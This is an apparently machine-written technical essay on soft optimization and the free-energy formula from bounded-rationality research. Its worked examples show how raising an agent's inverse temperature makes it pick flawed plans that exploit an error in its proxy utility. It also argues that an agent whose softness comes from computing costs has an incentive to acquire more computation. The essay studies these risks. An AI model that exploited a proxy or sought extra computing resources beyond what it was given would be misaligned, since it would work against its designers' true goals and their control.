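# Soft Optimization, the Price of Computation, and the Incentive to Optimize Harder

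## Soft choice, inverse temperature and the two reasons for it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, and a utility function gives each option a score. The textbook agent is a maximizer, which always chooses the option with the highest score. A soft optimizer is more likely to choose options with higher scores, but it does not always choose the best one. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when Herbert Simon proposed that decision-makers with limited resources settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

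An agent might choose softly for two different reasons. Finding the best option takes computation, and the agent may run out of it or choose not to use more. Or the agent may doubt the scores and hold back from the top-scoring options because they may only look best. The reason matters when the agent's circumstances change. Presumably, an agent that chooses softly only because computation is scarce would stop doing so once computation became plentiful, and would have a motive to acquire more if it could.

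Harder optimization is worrying because an agent usually scores its options by a proxy, U, which may differ from the true value, V, that its designers want. If the utility function were perfect, optimizing harder would only produce better results. But a proxy can agree with V on nearly all ordinary options and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones. If those options score highest, a maximizer picks them every time.

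### The free-energy formula

The standard model of soft choice begins with a base policy p₀, the probabilities with which the agent would pick each option before any deliberation. Deliberation turns p₀ into a new distribution p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far p has moved:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

The sum runs over all options x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as the agent shifts probability towards options that were unlikely under p₀. If the agent chooses a single option x with certainty, the divergence is −log p₀(x) nats, which is 2.3 nats when p₀(x) is 1/10 and 6.9 nats when it is 1/1000.

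The agent then picks the distribution p that maximizes its free energy:

F = E[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

E[U] is the average proxy score under p. The number β, which is positive, is the inverse temperature. Its reciprocal λ = 1/β is the information price, meaning the amount of utility that the agent gives up for each nat of movement away from the base policy. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)).

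For any distribution q the agent might choose, the free energy equals (1/β) log Z minus (1/β) KL(q‖p), where p is the solution just given. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so p is the unique best choice and the best attainable free energy is (1/β) log Z.

In this solution, raising an option's proxy score U by one unit multiplies its odds against any other option by e^β. An option with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of U, because doubling every score has the same effect on choice as doubling β.

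As β approaches 0, the penalty for moving away from p₀ grows without bound, so p returns to p₀ and the value (1/β) log Z approaches the average score under the base policy. As β goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes, all the probability concentrates on the top-scoring option, and the value approaches the highest score available. Between these limits, the value increases with β.

The vocabulary comes from statistical physics, where a system at a fixed temperature minimizes a quantity of the same form, so "lowering the temperature" means raising β. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which applies the formula to consumer demand, states that only the mathematical form is borrowed and that no literal temperature is involved. It also treats a price on information and a cap on information as two versions of the same problem, since for every price there is a cap, in nats, that leads to the same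 choices. Some papers use α for the quantity called β here, and others use it for λ.

### Three kinds of plan

In an invented example of the formula, an agent has to pick a plan. Under its base policy, 90% of plans are ordinary, with a proxy score and a true value of 0. Another 9.9% are good, with a proxy score and a true value of 1. The remaining 0.1% are flawed plans that exploit a mistake in the proxy, so they score 2 but have a true value of −5.

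At β = 2, the objective deducts half a unit of proxy score per nat of information. Multiplying each base probability by exp(2U) gives weights of 0.9 for ordinary plans, 0.099 × 7.39 = 0.73 for good ones and 0.001 × 54.6 = 0.055 for flawed ones. Dividing these weights by their sum, Z = 1.69, gives the choice probabilities.

| | Ordinary | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score U | 0 | 1 | 2 |
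| True value V | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Probability as β → 0 (base policy) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability at β = 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% |
| Probability as β → ∞ (maximizer) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moderate optimization helps the designers somewhat here. Between the base policy and β = 2, the average proxy score rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the average true value from 0.09 to 0.27, because most of the shifted probability goes to good plans. Flawed plans become 32 times as likely, but they are still rare enough that the gains outweigh the damage. A maximizer gets a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −5.

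The agent at β = 2 has moved 0.47 nats from its base policy. A penalty of half a unit per nat subtracts 0.24 from its expected score, leaving a free energy of 0.26. An agent with no penalty but a hard cap of 0.47 nats would choose in the same proportions. The number of plans in each class doesn't matter either. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows that Z stays the same however finely the options are divided, provided the scores are adjusted to match. No adjustment is needed when all plans in a class share one score.

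### The other temperature

The word "temperature" has a different meaning in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The glossary from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes temperature as a control on the randomness of this process. The programming site Real Python explains that the software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely.

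Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favors probable text, which may or may not serve the system's goals, if it has any. A model could pursue a single plan at a high temperature while varying its wording a great deal, and a model with a temperature near zero could reliably produce text in which nobody pursues anything. Some developers have removed the setting from users' control. Real Python reports that Anthropic's API accepts only the value 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. This restriction does not show how hard those models optimize.

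Lowering the sampling temperature does not consistently sharpen a preference for probable *texts*. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves this and gives a two-token example. The most likely text begins with "a" and has a weight of 0.40, while two others begin with "b" and have weights of 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole texts favours "a" as the first token, by 0.16 to 0.125. Halving the temperature instead squares the weights of the first tokens, which favours "b" by 0.25 to 0.16, although both texts that begin with "b" are less likely than the one that begins with "a". *Power-SMC* (2026), which builds a faster sampler for whole texts, attributes the mismatch to normalization, because temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token, whereas sharpening whole texts requires a single rescaling at the end. The β in the free-energy formula applies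 to complete options, scored by U, and is the only temperature parameter that matters for the argument about computation.

### Cost and distrust

The formula entered the theory of limited rationality largely through Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. Their early version, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011), gives the example of someone with savings to invest, who could go on reading about the options indefinitely but loses out in the meantime. Their fuller treatment, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012), derives the penalty from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities: the cost depends only on the probability of the narrower set given the wider one, the costs of successive steps add up, and reaching a less probable set costs more. Only one family of functions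 satisfies all three, −(1/β) log p, where p is that probability and 1/β is the rate of exchange between information and utility. The physical model is a gas molecule in a box, where using a piston to push the molecule into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p.

On this first reading, the agent would prefer the top-scoring option but falls short of it because search uses up scarce resources. Ortega and colleagues give a procedure that connects this softness to the amount of search. The agent draws a plan at random from its base policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest score available. If it rejects the plan, it draws again. The accepted plans follow the free-energy solution exactly. In the three-plan example at β = 2, the agent accepts every flawed plan it draws, 13.5% of the good ones and 1.8% of the ordinary ones, and it needs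 about 32 draws on average. At β = 0, one draw is enough. As β goes to infinity, the agent accepts only flawed plans, and finding one takes 1,000 draws on average. In Ortega and Braun's account, the agent searches until its resources run out, without weighing the effort itself, and the free energy describes the outcome as an outside observer would see it. The KL divergence is only one way of accounting for effort. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, point out that the actual effort depends on the search method. For example, checking a list item by item takes far longer than repeatedly halving a sorted one. They treat the KL penalty as a baseline for cases where nothing is known about the method.

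On the second reading, the agent could easily find the top-scoring option but stays near its base policy because U may be wrong. It gives up some proxy score in exchange for protection against errors in the proxy. Economists used the mathematics this way before Ortega and Braun did. They adopted methods from robust control, the engineering of systems that must work even when the model of them is faulty, to deal with models that might be misspecified. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connected the two readings by proving that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who can lower the agent's payoffs but incurs a penalty for doing so. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the result to agents that act over many steps.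 They also suggested that an agent unsure of its estimate of the reward can express that uncertainty as a penalty of strength 1/β, so a smaller β means more caution. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) presents the same maximization as both a model of limited resources and a robust control problem. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, describes a "double reading" in which a single quantity is both the penalty for using information and the extra loss that a worst-case disturbance would cause.

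For any given β, the two readings predict the same choice probabilities, which are 53%, 43% and 3% in the example. They differ in what determines β. If λ is the price of computation, a cheaper processor lowers λ and raises β, so the agent becomes more likely to choose the flawed plan even though its proxy hasn't changed. If λ reflects how far the proxy might be wrong, a cheaper processor gives the agent no reason to change λ, because the proxy is as doubtful as before.

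## What a higher inverse temperature is worth to the agent

An agent's softness is cost-based if it exists only because deliberation uses scarce computation. According to the free-energy formula, such an agent would want a more efficient processor, because every rise in β is a gain by the agent's own measure unless all its options have the same score. The distribution of scores determines how large the gain is and how much the agent would give up for it.

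### The gain from a small rise

The best free energy that the agent can attain is F(β) = (1/β) log Z. Its slope is

dF/dβ = KL(p‖p₀) / β²

Raising β lowers the penalty per nat, and the agent adjusts its choice probabilities in response. By the envelope theorem, only the lower penalty matters for a small rise. The objective is smooth and the old probabilities already maximized it at the old β, so adjusting them slightly has almost no effect on its value. The penalty per nat is 1/β, which falls at rate 1/β² as β rises. Since the penalty applies to KL nats, the agent's objective rises at rate KL/β².

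The result is simpler in terms of the information price λ = 1/β:

dF/dλ = −KL(p‖p₀)

A small cut in the price raises the agent's free energy by about the size of the cut times the number of nats the agent already uses. At β = 2, the agent in the three-plan example uses 0.47 nats at a price of 0.5, so a price cut of 0.01 raises its free energy by about 0.005. A large cut raises it by more than this product, because the agent uses more nats as the price falls. If the price λ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the product is 0.08, but the full gain is 0.14.

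Expected proxy utility, which leaves out the charge for information, also rises:

dE[U]/dβ = Var(U)

Var(U) is the variance of the proxy score under the agent's current choice probabilities. As β increases, the probability of each option changes at a rate of p(x)(U(x) − E[U]), so options that score above the current average become more likely and those below it less likely. Multiplying these rates by the scores and adding them up gives the rate at which the expected score rises, which equals the variance. An agent whose likely choices all score about the same therefore has little to gain from a higher β. At β = 2 the variance is 0.31, so raising β to 2.1 adds about 0.03 to the expected score.

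The divergence grows with β at a rate of β Var(U). *Choice at Finite Capacity* states in one proposition that it falls as β rises. That must be a slip, since the divergence is already zero at β = 0, where the agent stays at its base policy.

| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| Expected proxy utility | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
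| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1.36 | 4.18 | 6.86 |
| Value of one more unit of β (KL/β²) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The difference between expected proxy utility and free energy is the agent's total information penalty. It rises from 0.24 at β = 2 to about 0.91 at β = 6, then falls to 0.69 at β = 10. Over the first part of that range, the penalty per unit of information falls, but the agent uses enough additional information that the total penalty rises.

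### Letting the agent buy β

So far β has been fixed by the agent's circumstances, as it is in *Choice at Finite Capacity*. The consumer in that paper has an information budget and a money budget, each with its own price, but cannot spend money to enlarge the information budget. A machine, in the paper, has whatever capacity its designers chose.

In some economic models, the decision-maker chooses β. Friedman (2020), in *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, studies games in which each player first picks a precision parameter, equivalent to β, and gives up some payoff for it. The players then choose their moves softly with that precision. In the similar model of Gressani (2015), *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, players weigh the advantages and disadvantages of being more rational. Friedman's players take the others' behavior as given when they choose their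 precision. The derivatives above have a similar limit, because they assume that the scores stay the same when β rises, and an opponent who noticed the increase might change them.

For a single agent the problem is short. The information price λ is a running cost, like the electricity that a processor uses. To lower it, the agent has to obtain a better processor, which costs C(β). The agent therefore maximizes F(β) − C(β), and any purchase at which it is content to stop must satisfy

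KL(p‖p₀) / β² = C′(β)

The left side is the value of a little more β and the right side is its marginal price.

Suppose the agent in the example starts at its base policy, with β = 0 and a free energy of 0.101, and can buy β at a constant price of 0.10 per unit. The condition holds at two points, near β = 1.5 and near β = 8.2. Stopping at the lower point would leave the agent with a net value of about 0.06, less than the 0.101 it started with. At the higher point the net value is 0.34, so the agent buys about 8.2 units.

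As the price rises to 0.132, the agent buys slightly less β. At that price it would buy 6.8 units, which raise its free energy from 0.101 to 1, a gain of 0.899 that exactly equals their cost. At any higher price it buys nothing, so demand drops abruptly from 6.8 to 0. The agent's behavior changes just as abruptly. When β drops from 6.8 to 0, the probability that it picks a flawed plan falls from 90% to 0.1%, and the probability that it picks an ordinary one rises from 0.1% to 90%.

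The jump comes from increasing returns. A small increase in β moves some probability from ordinary plans to good ones but leaves flawed plans almost as rare as before. The weight of the flawed plans grows as e^(2β), so they start to matter only after the agent has bought several units. The value of a further unit rises from 0.05 at the start to a peak of 0.17 near β = 4.5, so early units that aren't worth their price on their own can be worth buying as part of a large purchase.

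Not every set of options has this property. Near β = 0, the value of another unit is half the variance of the scores under the base policy. It rises at first if the scores have a long tail of rare, high values (a positive third central moment). With two equally likely plans that score 0 and 1, the value of a unit starts at 0.125 and only falls, so demand fades out smoothly. Demand is likely to jump where the best options are rare, and a faulty proxy is also most dangerous there.

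An agent whose β is already fairly high will pay a higher price to raise it further. If the example agent has β = 2 for free, it has passed the unprofitable early stretch and will buy more at any price below about 0.156. At that price it raises β straight to about 5.8. So if two agents have the same proxy and base policy but start at different values of β, the one with the higher β can buy more at prices between 0.132 and 0.156 while the other buys none.

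### Lumpy demand in economics

Economists found similar jumps when they studied the demand for information about the world. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued that the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If so, any useful information must have increasing returns over some range. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that Radner and Stiglitz also gave examples in which their assumptions did not hold and returns diminished throughout.

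*The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) studies a decision-maker who is unsure which of two states the world is in and can buy any number of noisy observations. The marginal value of observations starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As the price rises, demand suddenly drops to zero, and buyers spend at least 2.5% of the stakes on average. In *Better may be worse* (Mattsson, Voorneveld and Weibull, 2004), a decision-maker can pay for more precise signals about the merits of several alternatives, and the best level of precision can also jump as its cost changes.

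Unlike these buyers, who lack facts, the agent in the free-energy model may already have the facts but lacks time to think about them. The parallel still shows that lumpy demand is not limited to the invented example or the exponential formula.

The jump depends on whether the agent buys β or individual nats. Buying β lowers the price of all the agent's later deliberation. The agent could instead pay a fixed price λ for each nat as it uses it. The last nat used adds 1/β to the agent's expected proxy score, and this amount falls steadily as the agent uses more, so the agent keeps buying nats until 1/β = λ. This is the original free-energy problem, and the agent's use of information changes smoothly with the price.

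### Why a positive price leaves β finite

In the example, the divergence can never exceed 6.9 nats, its value when the agent chooses a flawed plan with certainty. Another unit of β is therefore never worth more than 6.9/β². That bound falls below any positive price once β is large enough, so the agent fully maximizes only if computation is free. Cutting the price a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001 per unit, raises the amount of β the agent buys tenfold, from about 26 units to about 263.

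*Choice at Finite Capacity* illustrates the same limit with a consumer who divides a budget between two goods. At β = 4, the consumer's purchases of the first good have a standard deviation of 0.38. This halves each time β quadruples, to 0.19 at β = 16 and 0.09 at β = 64. It reaches zero only when β is infinite, where the consumer always buys the best bundle.

This should not reassure anyone much, because at β = 26 the chance that the agent picks anything other than a flawed plan is less than one in a billion. By definition the agent is not a maximizer, but no observer could distinguish it from one. The argument about computation requires the agent to end up close to maximizing, and a modestly low price of computation is enough for that.

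The limit also requires the scores to have a ceiling. Suppose scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution with variance σ², so that better options always exist but are increasingly unlikely. Free energy then equals the average score plus βσ²/2. Each additional unit of β is worth σ²/2 regardless of the agent's current β, so if the price per unit is lower than that, the agent always gains by increasing β. Real scores presumably have a ceiling, but it could be far above anything the agent would find at its current β.

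The agent will pay more for β when the stakes are higher. If every score in the example doubled, the highest price it would pay per unit of β would quadruple, from 0.132 to 0.53. Reuse has a similar effect, because the agent can use the same processor for many decisions. If it faces a thousand separate decisions like the one in the example, a unit of β that costs 10 in total costs only 0.01 per decision, and the agent buys 26 units. It would buy none at a price of 10 per unit if it faced only one such decision.

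Economic models disagree about whether wealth has the same effect. In *Information and Inequality* (Lei, 2019), investors can buy information about their expected returns. Wealthy investors buy more of it, so they put a larger share of their money into assets with higher yields and become wealthier still. But in *Optimal Amount of Attention to Capital Income Risk*, households have a limited capacity to process information, and those with more initial wealth choose to pay less attention to the risk, even though attention raises expected utility. Perhaps a given mistake matters less to a household with large savings. The rule about stakes concerns differences in utility, and a richer agent need not have more utility at stake.

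### Whether KL divergence measures computation

All of this assumes that nats are a fair measure of computing effort. Ortega and colleagues defend the assumption with a model of search. The agent has a large, unstructured set of possibilities and wants to land in a smaller target set inside it. It draws possibilities at random until one falls in the target. If a fraction P of the possibilities are in the target, the agent needs 1/P draws on average. Ortega and Braun's logarithmic cost then becomes

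cost = (1/β) log(expected number of draws)

Each extra nat multiplies the expected number of draws by e, about 2.7, but always adds 1/β to the cost. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 therefore adds no more to the cost than going from one draw to two, even though 1,000 extra draws would use far more electricity than one.

This model also differs from the free-energy solution. In the example at β = 2, the agent has moved 0.47 nats from its base policy, which would correspond to 1.6 draws, but the accept-or-reject procedure that produces this distribution needs 32 draws. In general, the logarithm of the number of draws exceeds the KL divergence by β times the difference between the top score and the average score. The two measures converge as the agent concentrates on the top-scoring plans, but for a soft agent the divergence can greatly underestimate the number of draws needed.

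The number of draws that a given β requires depends on how common the nearly best options are. Ortega and colleagues simulated the procedure with a million policies, all equally likely under the base policy. They squared evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and assigned the results to the policies at random as scores. For each value of β, they ran 300 searches and recorded the accepted policy's score and the number of policies inspected. As β increased, the number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion, while the average score rose by less and less.

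The formula reproduces this pattern. At β = 10, the agent inspects about 19 of the million policies and gets an average score of 0.89. At β = 100, it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99. The number inspected grows slowly because nearly perfect policies are common in this set, so the agent doesn't have to find a rare one. In the three-plan example, the same procedure takes 6 draws at β = 1, 123 at β = 3 and 586 at β = 5, then levels off towards 1,000. A simulation in which nearly perfect policies are so common is weak evidence about how much search it takes to find a rare exploit.

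The draws are independent, so the agent can make them in parallel, as Ortega and colleagues note. If the agent is short of time, more processors can give it a higher β with almost no extra delay, although the total computation still goes up.

### Paying by the draw

An agent that pays for each draw and knows how common each kind of plan is would do better without the free-energy rule. Its best strategy is to stop drawing once its plan reaches a cutoff. One more draw improves its score by 0.101 on average when it holds an ordinary plan, but by only 0.001 when it holds a good one, because it then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining one point.

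At any price between 0.001 and 0.101 per draw, the agent should therefore accept the first plan that isn't ordinary. This cutoff rule is satisficing in Simon's original sense. It takes ten draws on average and yields an average score of 1.01, and only 1% of the plans it accepts are flawed. The accept-or-reject procedure, tuned to also average ten draws, yields about 0.30 because it often rejects good plans.

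When the price falls below 0.001 per draw, the agent should reject even good plans and keep drawing until it finds a flawed one, which makes it a maximizer at a positive price. The claim that only free computation produces maximization therefore depends on how the free-energy model prices effort. If effort is priced per draw and the best option has a fixed chance of turning up, the agent maximizes once the price is low enough. This strengthens the argument about computation, though the agent becomes a maximizer in steps rather than along the smooth exponential curve.

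Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest another link between β and sampling: the agent draws β options and takes the best. They prove that, once β is large enough, the difference between this rule's choice probabilities and the free-energy agent's shrinks exponentially as β grows. But the theorem allows the draws to come from any distribution that gives every option some probability, so it shows that both rules end up at the top-scoring option but implies little about moderate values of β. In the example, the best of ten plans drawn from the base policy is flawed 1% of the time, while the free-energy agent at β = 10 chooses a flawed plan 99.6% of the time. Matching that figure would take the best of about 5,400 draws.

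### Better algorithms

If the options are structured enough for the agent to search by repeated halving, it can find any one of a thousand plans with about ten yes-or-no questions. Ten questions give ten bits, or 6.9 nats, so the effort here is proportional to the KL divergence. Making the target twice as rare adds one question, whereas under random sampling it doubles the work. The logarithmic penalty therefore suits a well-organized search much better than it suits the random search that Ortega and colleagues used to motivate it.

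Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, use KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource, arguing that every resource must increase with the amount of information processed. This is a weaker claim than proportionality, but the free-energy solution still has the highest expected proxy score for any given number of nats. So if the true cost depends only on the divergence and increases with it, the agent's choices stay on the same curve from base policy to maximizer. The cost function only determines how far along the curve the agent goes, so the thresholds of 0.132 and 6.8 would change.

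The basic incentive requires even fewer assumptions. Let c(p) be the computation required to choose with probabilities p, in any unit, and let λ be the price per unit. The agent maximizes E[U] − λc(p), and by the same envelope reasoning a small cut in λ is worth c(p) times the size of the cut. Any agent that uses computation therefore gains when λ falls, provided that it can weigh computation against utility. A better algorithm lowers c(p), so the agent could also become sharper by improving its search methods, without acquiring new processors.

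## Whether the agent can reason about its own computing costs

An agent that buys computation must be able to weigh it against utility, but Ortega and Lee assume that the agent can't do this. In their account, as in Ortega and Braun's, the agent pursues U until its resources run out, and only an outside observer would describe it as maximizing free energy. The information price λ is then part of the observer's description, so it seems wrong to say that the agent wants λ to fall.

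### The regress argument

Ortega and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that reasoning about the cost of reasoning never ends. Suppose that a policy π has utility U(π) and that evaluating it costs C(π). An agent that accounts for this cost maximizes U′(π) = U(π) − C(π). Maximizing U′ is a problem of the same form, with its own cost C′(π), so the agent should maximize U′(π) − C′(π) instead. That problem also has a cost, and so on forever. They add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before it, and conclude that no agent can fully grasp its own resources for deliberation.

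One proposal is to model deliberation as a game in which the agent doesn't know its exact payoffs. Nature secretly picks a penalty for deliberating. The agent produces a series of provisional answers, each the best for a different possible penalty. It learns the actual penalty only when it is interrupted, and its latest answer then becomes its choice. The agent never has to estimate the penalty for its own deliberation.

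Because of the regress, an agent cannot account exactly for every cost of its own thinking, but it can still estimate the main costs and ignore the rest. Ortega and colleagues accept that agents may reason this way, and object only to making such reasoning the formal definition of limited rationality. A rough estimate is enough for deciding on a purchase, just as people buy faster computers without first calculating how long they should spend choosing one.

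The claim that the higher problem is harder has more support. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) derives hardness results for three basic versions of the problem of choosing what to deliberate about. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a case small enough that the work can be counted. An agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate it doesn't know. A success is worth 1, and each simulation of the unknown option subtracts, say, 0.001. A theorem in the paper implies that the best strategy never runs more than 247 simulations. But to work out that strategy exactly, the agent would have to consider about 31,000 possible tallies of successes and failures, so planning the search takes far more work than the search itself. The planning can still be worthwhile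 if the agent does it once and reuses the result for later decisions of the same kind.

### Choosing computations by their value

Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to think about and for how long, is older than the free-energy model. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that a program should select computations by how much they are likely to improve its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their rule, which defines the value of a computation as the improvement in the final decision the agent can expect from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops computing and acts.

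Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied a similar trade-off to a program that monitors a patient in intensive care. The program can keep refining its estimate of the chance that the patient has a certain condition, but delay harms the patient. It should stop when further precision is no longer worth the delay, and if the patient's state becomes critical, it should switch to a cruder method that gives useful answers sooner. Horvitz admitted in a footnote that reasoning about computation in this way leads to an infinite regress unless something limits the effort at the higher level. Horvitz also stated that such a system returns to ordinary rationality once it has all the resources it needs, which is what the argument about computation predicts for cost-based softness.

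The limit on higher-level effort can be very cheap. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider an answer whose value after t seconds of work is 1 − e^(−kt), while each second of delay costs c. The best time to stop is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and a loss of c = 0.04 per second of delay, the agent should think for 9.2 seconds, which gives it a net value of 0.23. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for applying the formula, which reduces the net value by 0.0004. The agent spends this small, fixed time on the top level of reasoning and adds no level above it. If the loss per second doubles, the agent should stop after 2.2 seconds, and its net value falls to 0.02.

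Doubling the processor's speed doubles k, so under the same formula the agent stops after 8.0 seconds with a net value of 0.48. An agent that can apply the formula can therefore work out that the faster processor is worth about 0.24 per decision. Horvitz and Breese also study agents that first spend time planning how to solve a problem so that the rest of the work goes faster. These agents gain a little computing speed within a single decision.

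Practical systems often evaluate each computation as if it were the last, which is called myopic metareasoning. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that they do this because finding the best sequence of computations is so demanding that it would require another reasoner above the first. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends computing, the optimal rule does too. The myopic rule therefore errs by stopping too early, since changing a decision often takes several computations. An agent that judged hardware this way would probably buy too little, because it would miss purchases that pay off only when they are large.

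*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) also applies metareasoning to current AI agents, specifically those that operate graphical interfaces. It weighs costs and benefits when allocating effort to reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. It notes that more computation is not an objective in itself. The argument about computation doesn't need it to be one, because an agent can want computation purely for the better decisions it brings.

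### Judging programs instead of deliberations

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress in a different way. They agree that full metareasoning is seldom useful, because it takes time and is often harder than the decision it serves. They therefore apply the standard of rationality to whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the same environments. Such a program may contain no reasoning about computing costs. The definition also leaves out the work of finding such a program.

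Philosophers have taken a similar approach. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes two established responses to the regress. One weakens the norms of rationality, and the other judges behavior by the deliberation behind it.

One of Russell and Subramanian's designs closely resembles Ortega and Lee's interrupted agent. It runs a fixed series of decision procedures, and when a deadline arrives it acts on the best one it has completed. In Russell and Subramanian's example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running the procedures in that order gives an expected reward of 0.25. On a processor twice as fast, the same program would have an expected reward of 0.435, although it does not reason about computing costs.

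Russell and Subramanian prove that the quality of such an agent's answer never falls as it gets more time, because the agent keeps the best answer so far. The guarantee applies to whichever utility function scores the procedures. If that function is a faulty proxy, more time can still lower the answer's true value.

### The incentive under either account

An interrupted agent would thus do better, by its own measure, with more computation, and it can treat getting more as an ordinary action. In the formal model of *Learning to select computations*, a computation has no effects outside the agent. Buying a processor does have outside effects, so the agent can evaluate the purchase as it would evaluate buying a vehicle or hiring help. It only needs to predict that its later choices will score higher on U, which it could learn from its own record, and it can do this without knowing what its current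 deliberation costs.

This requires some self-knowledge. An agent that expected to finish every search would expect to find the best option on any processor, so it would see no point in a faster one. But the agent in Ortega and colleagues' formal model need not be that naive. It doesn't know when the interruption will come, and it has an answer ready for each time it might come.

If anything, the interrupted agent has the stronger incentive to raise β, because it counts the rise in its expected proxy score and leaves out the information penalty. In the three-plan example, each unit of β is worth at most 0.132 to an agent that starts at its base policy and values free energy, but up to about 0.29 to one that values only the expected score. Electricity and other running costs may still make a higher β worth less to the interrupted agent, but only if they reduce U.

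An agent that actually values free energy counts the cost of deliberation and stops increasing β when a further increase is worth less than it costs. For this agent, λ must be a price that better equipment can lower. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) makes the related, more general point that thinking can change some of the limits on thought, so those limits are part of what an agent optimizes.

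### Buying computation is also a soft choice

A soft agent doesn't always do what is best by its own measure, even when deciding whether to buy more computation. Suppose that the agent in the three-plan example has β = 2 and can move to β = 10 for a price of 0.05. Its free energy would rise from 0.26 to 1.31, for a net gain of about 1. Suppose also that its base policy gives this step a probability of 0.1% at each opportunity. At β = 2, a gain of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability to about 0.7%. The agent would therefore decline more than 99% of the time, even though it has an incentive to accept.

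The picture changes if the opportunity keeps coming back and the purchase is permanent. Suppose the agent judges each opportunity separately, and the total gain is 1 whenever it buys. The chance that it has bought after n opportunities is

1 − (1 − 0.0073)ⁿ

The probability that the agent has bought the computation at least once passes 50% after 95 opportunities and 95% after 407. Its chance of buying at any single opportunity stays low, but it needs to accept only once to end up with the computation.

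If the agent can also reverse the purchase, the result depends on how often the base policy does so. Suppose the base policy reverses it with probability 0.001, and the agent loses 1 unit by reversing. The agent then rarely reverses, and in the long run it has the extra computation 98% of the time. If the base probability is 0.1, that share falls to 33%.

The result also depends on the size of the gain. Once the gain exceeds about 3.5, the agent is more likely than not to buy at the first opportunity. The agent may also think harder about a major purchase than about everyday choices, since Ortega and colleagues and Gottwald and Braun both allow β to differ between steps. With β = 5 for the purchase decision and a gain of 1, the agent has a 13% chance of buying at each opportunity, and the chance that it has bought exceeds 95% after 22 opportunities.

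All of these figures assume that the agent makes a new random choice each time. An agent that chose once at random and kept that choice would have a 0.7% chance of ever buying.

### One penalty for the whole course of action

The designers could instead apply the free-energy formula to complete courses of action, each specifying what the agent does at every opportunity. The formula then multiplies the odds of *ever* buying by e², however many opportunities there are.

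| Opportunities | Base policy | Each opportunity judged separately | One penalty on the whole course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 52% | 44% |
| 407 | 33% | 95% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.9% | 93% |

The two methods add up the penalty in the same way, since Gottwald and Braun show that the KL divergence of a whole course equals the sum of the average divergences at its steps. They differ in how the agent values waiting. When Ortega and colleagues break a whole-course problem into steps, the utility of each step includes the free energy of the later ones. If the agent declines the first of 407 opportunities, the remaining 406 are worth 0.57 to it. It therefore gains only 0.43 by buying immediately, and the probability that it buys then is 0.24%. The probability rises to 0.7% at the last opportunity.

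The agent that judges each opportunity separately uses too much computation by the whole-course measure. Over 407 opportunities, it uses 1.08 nats on average and has a free energy of 0.41, while the whole-course agent uses 0.43 nats and has a free energy of 0.57.

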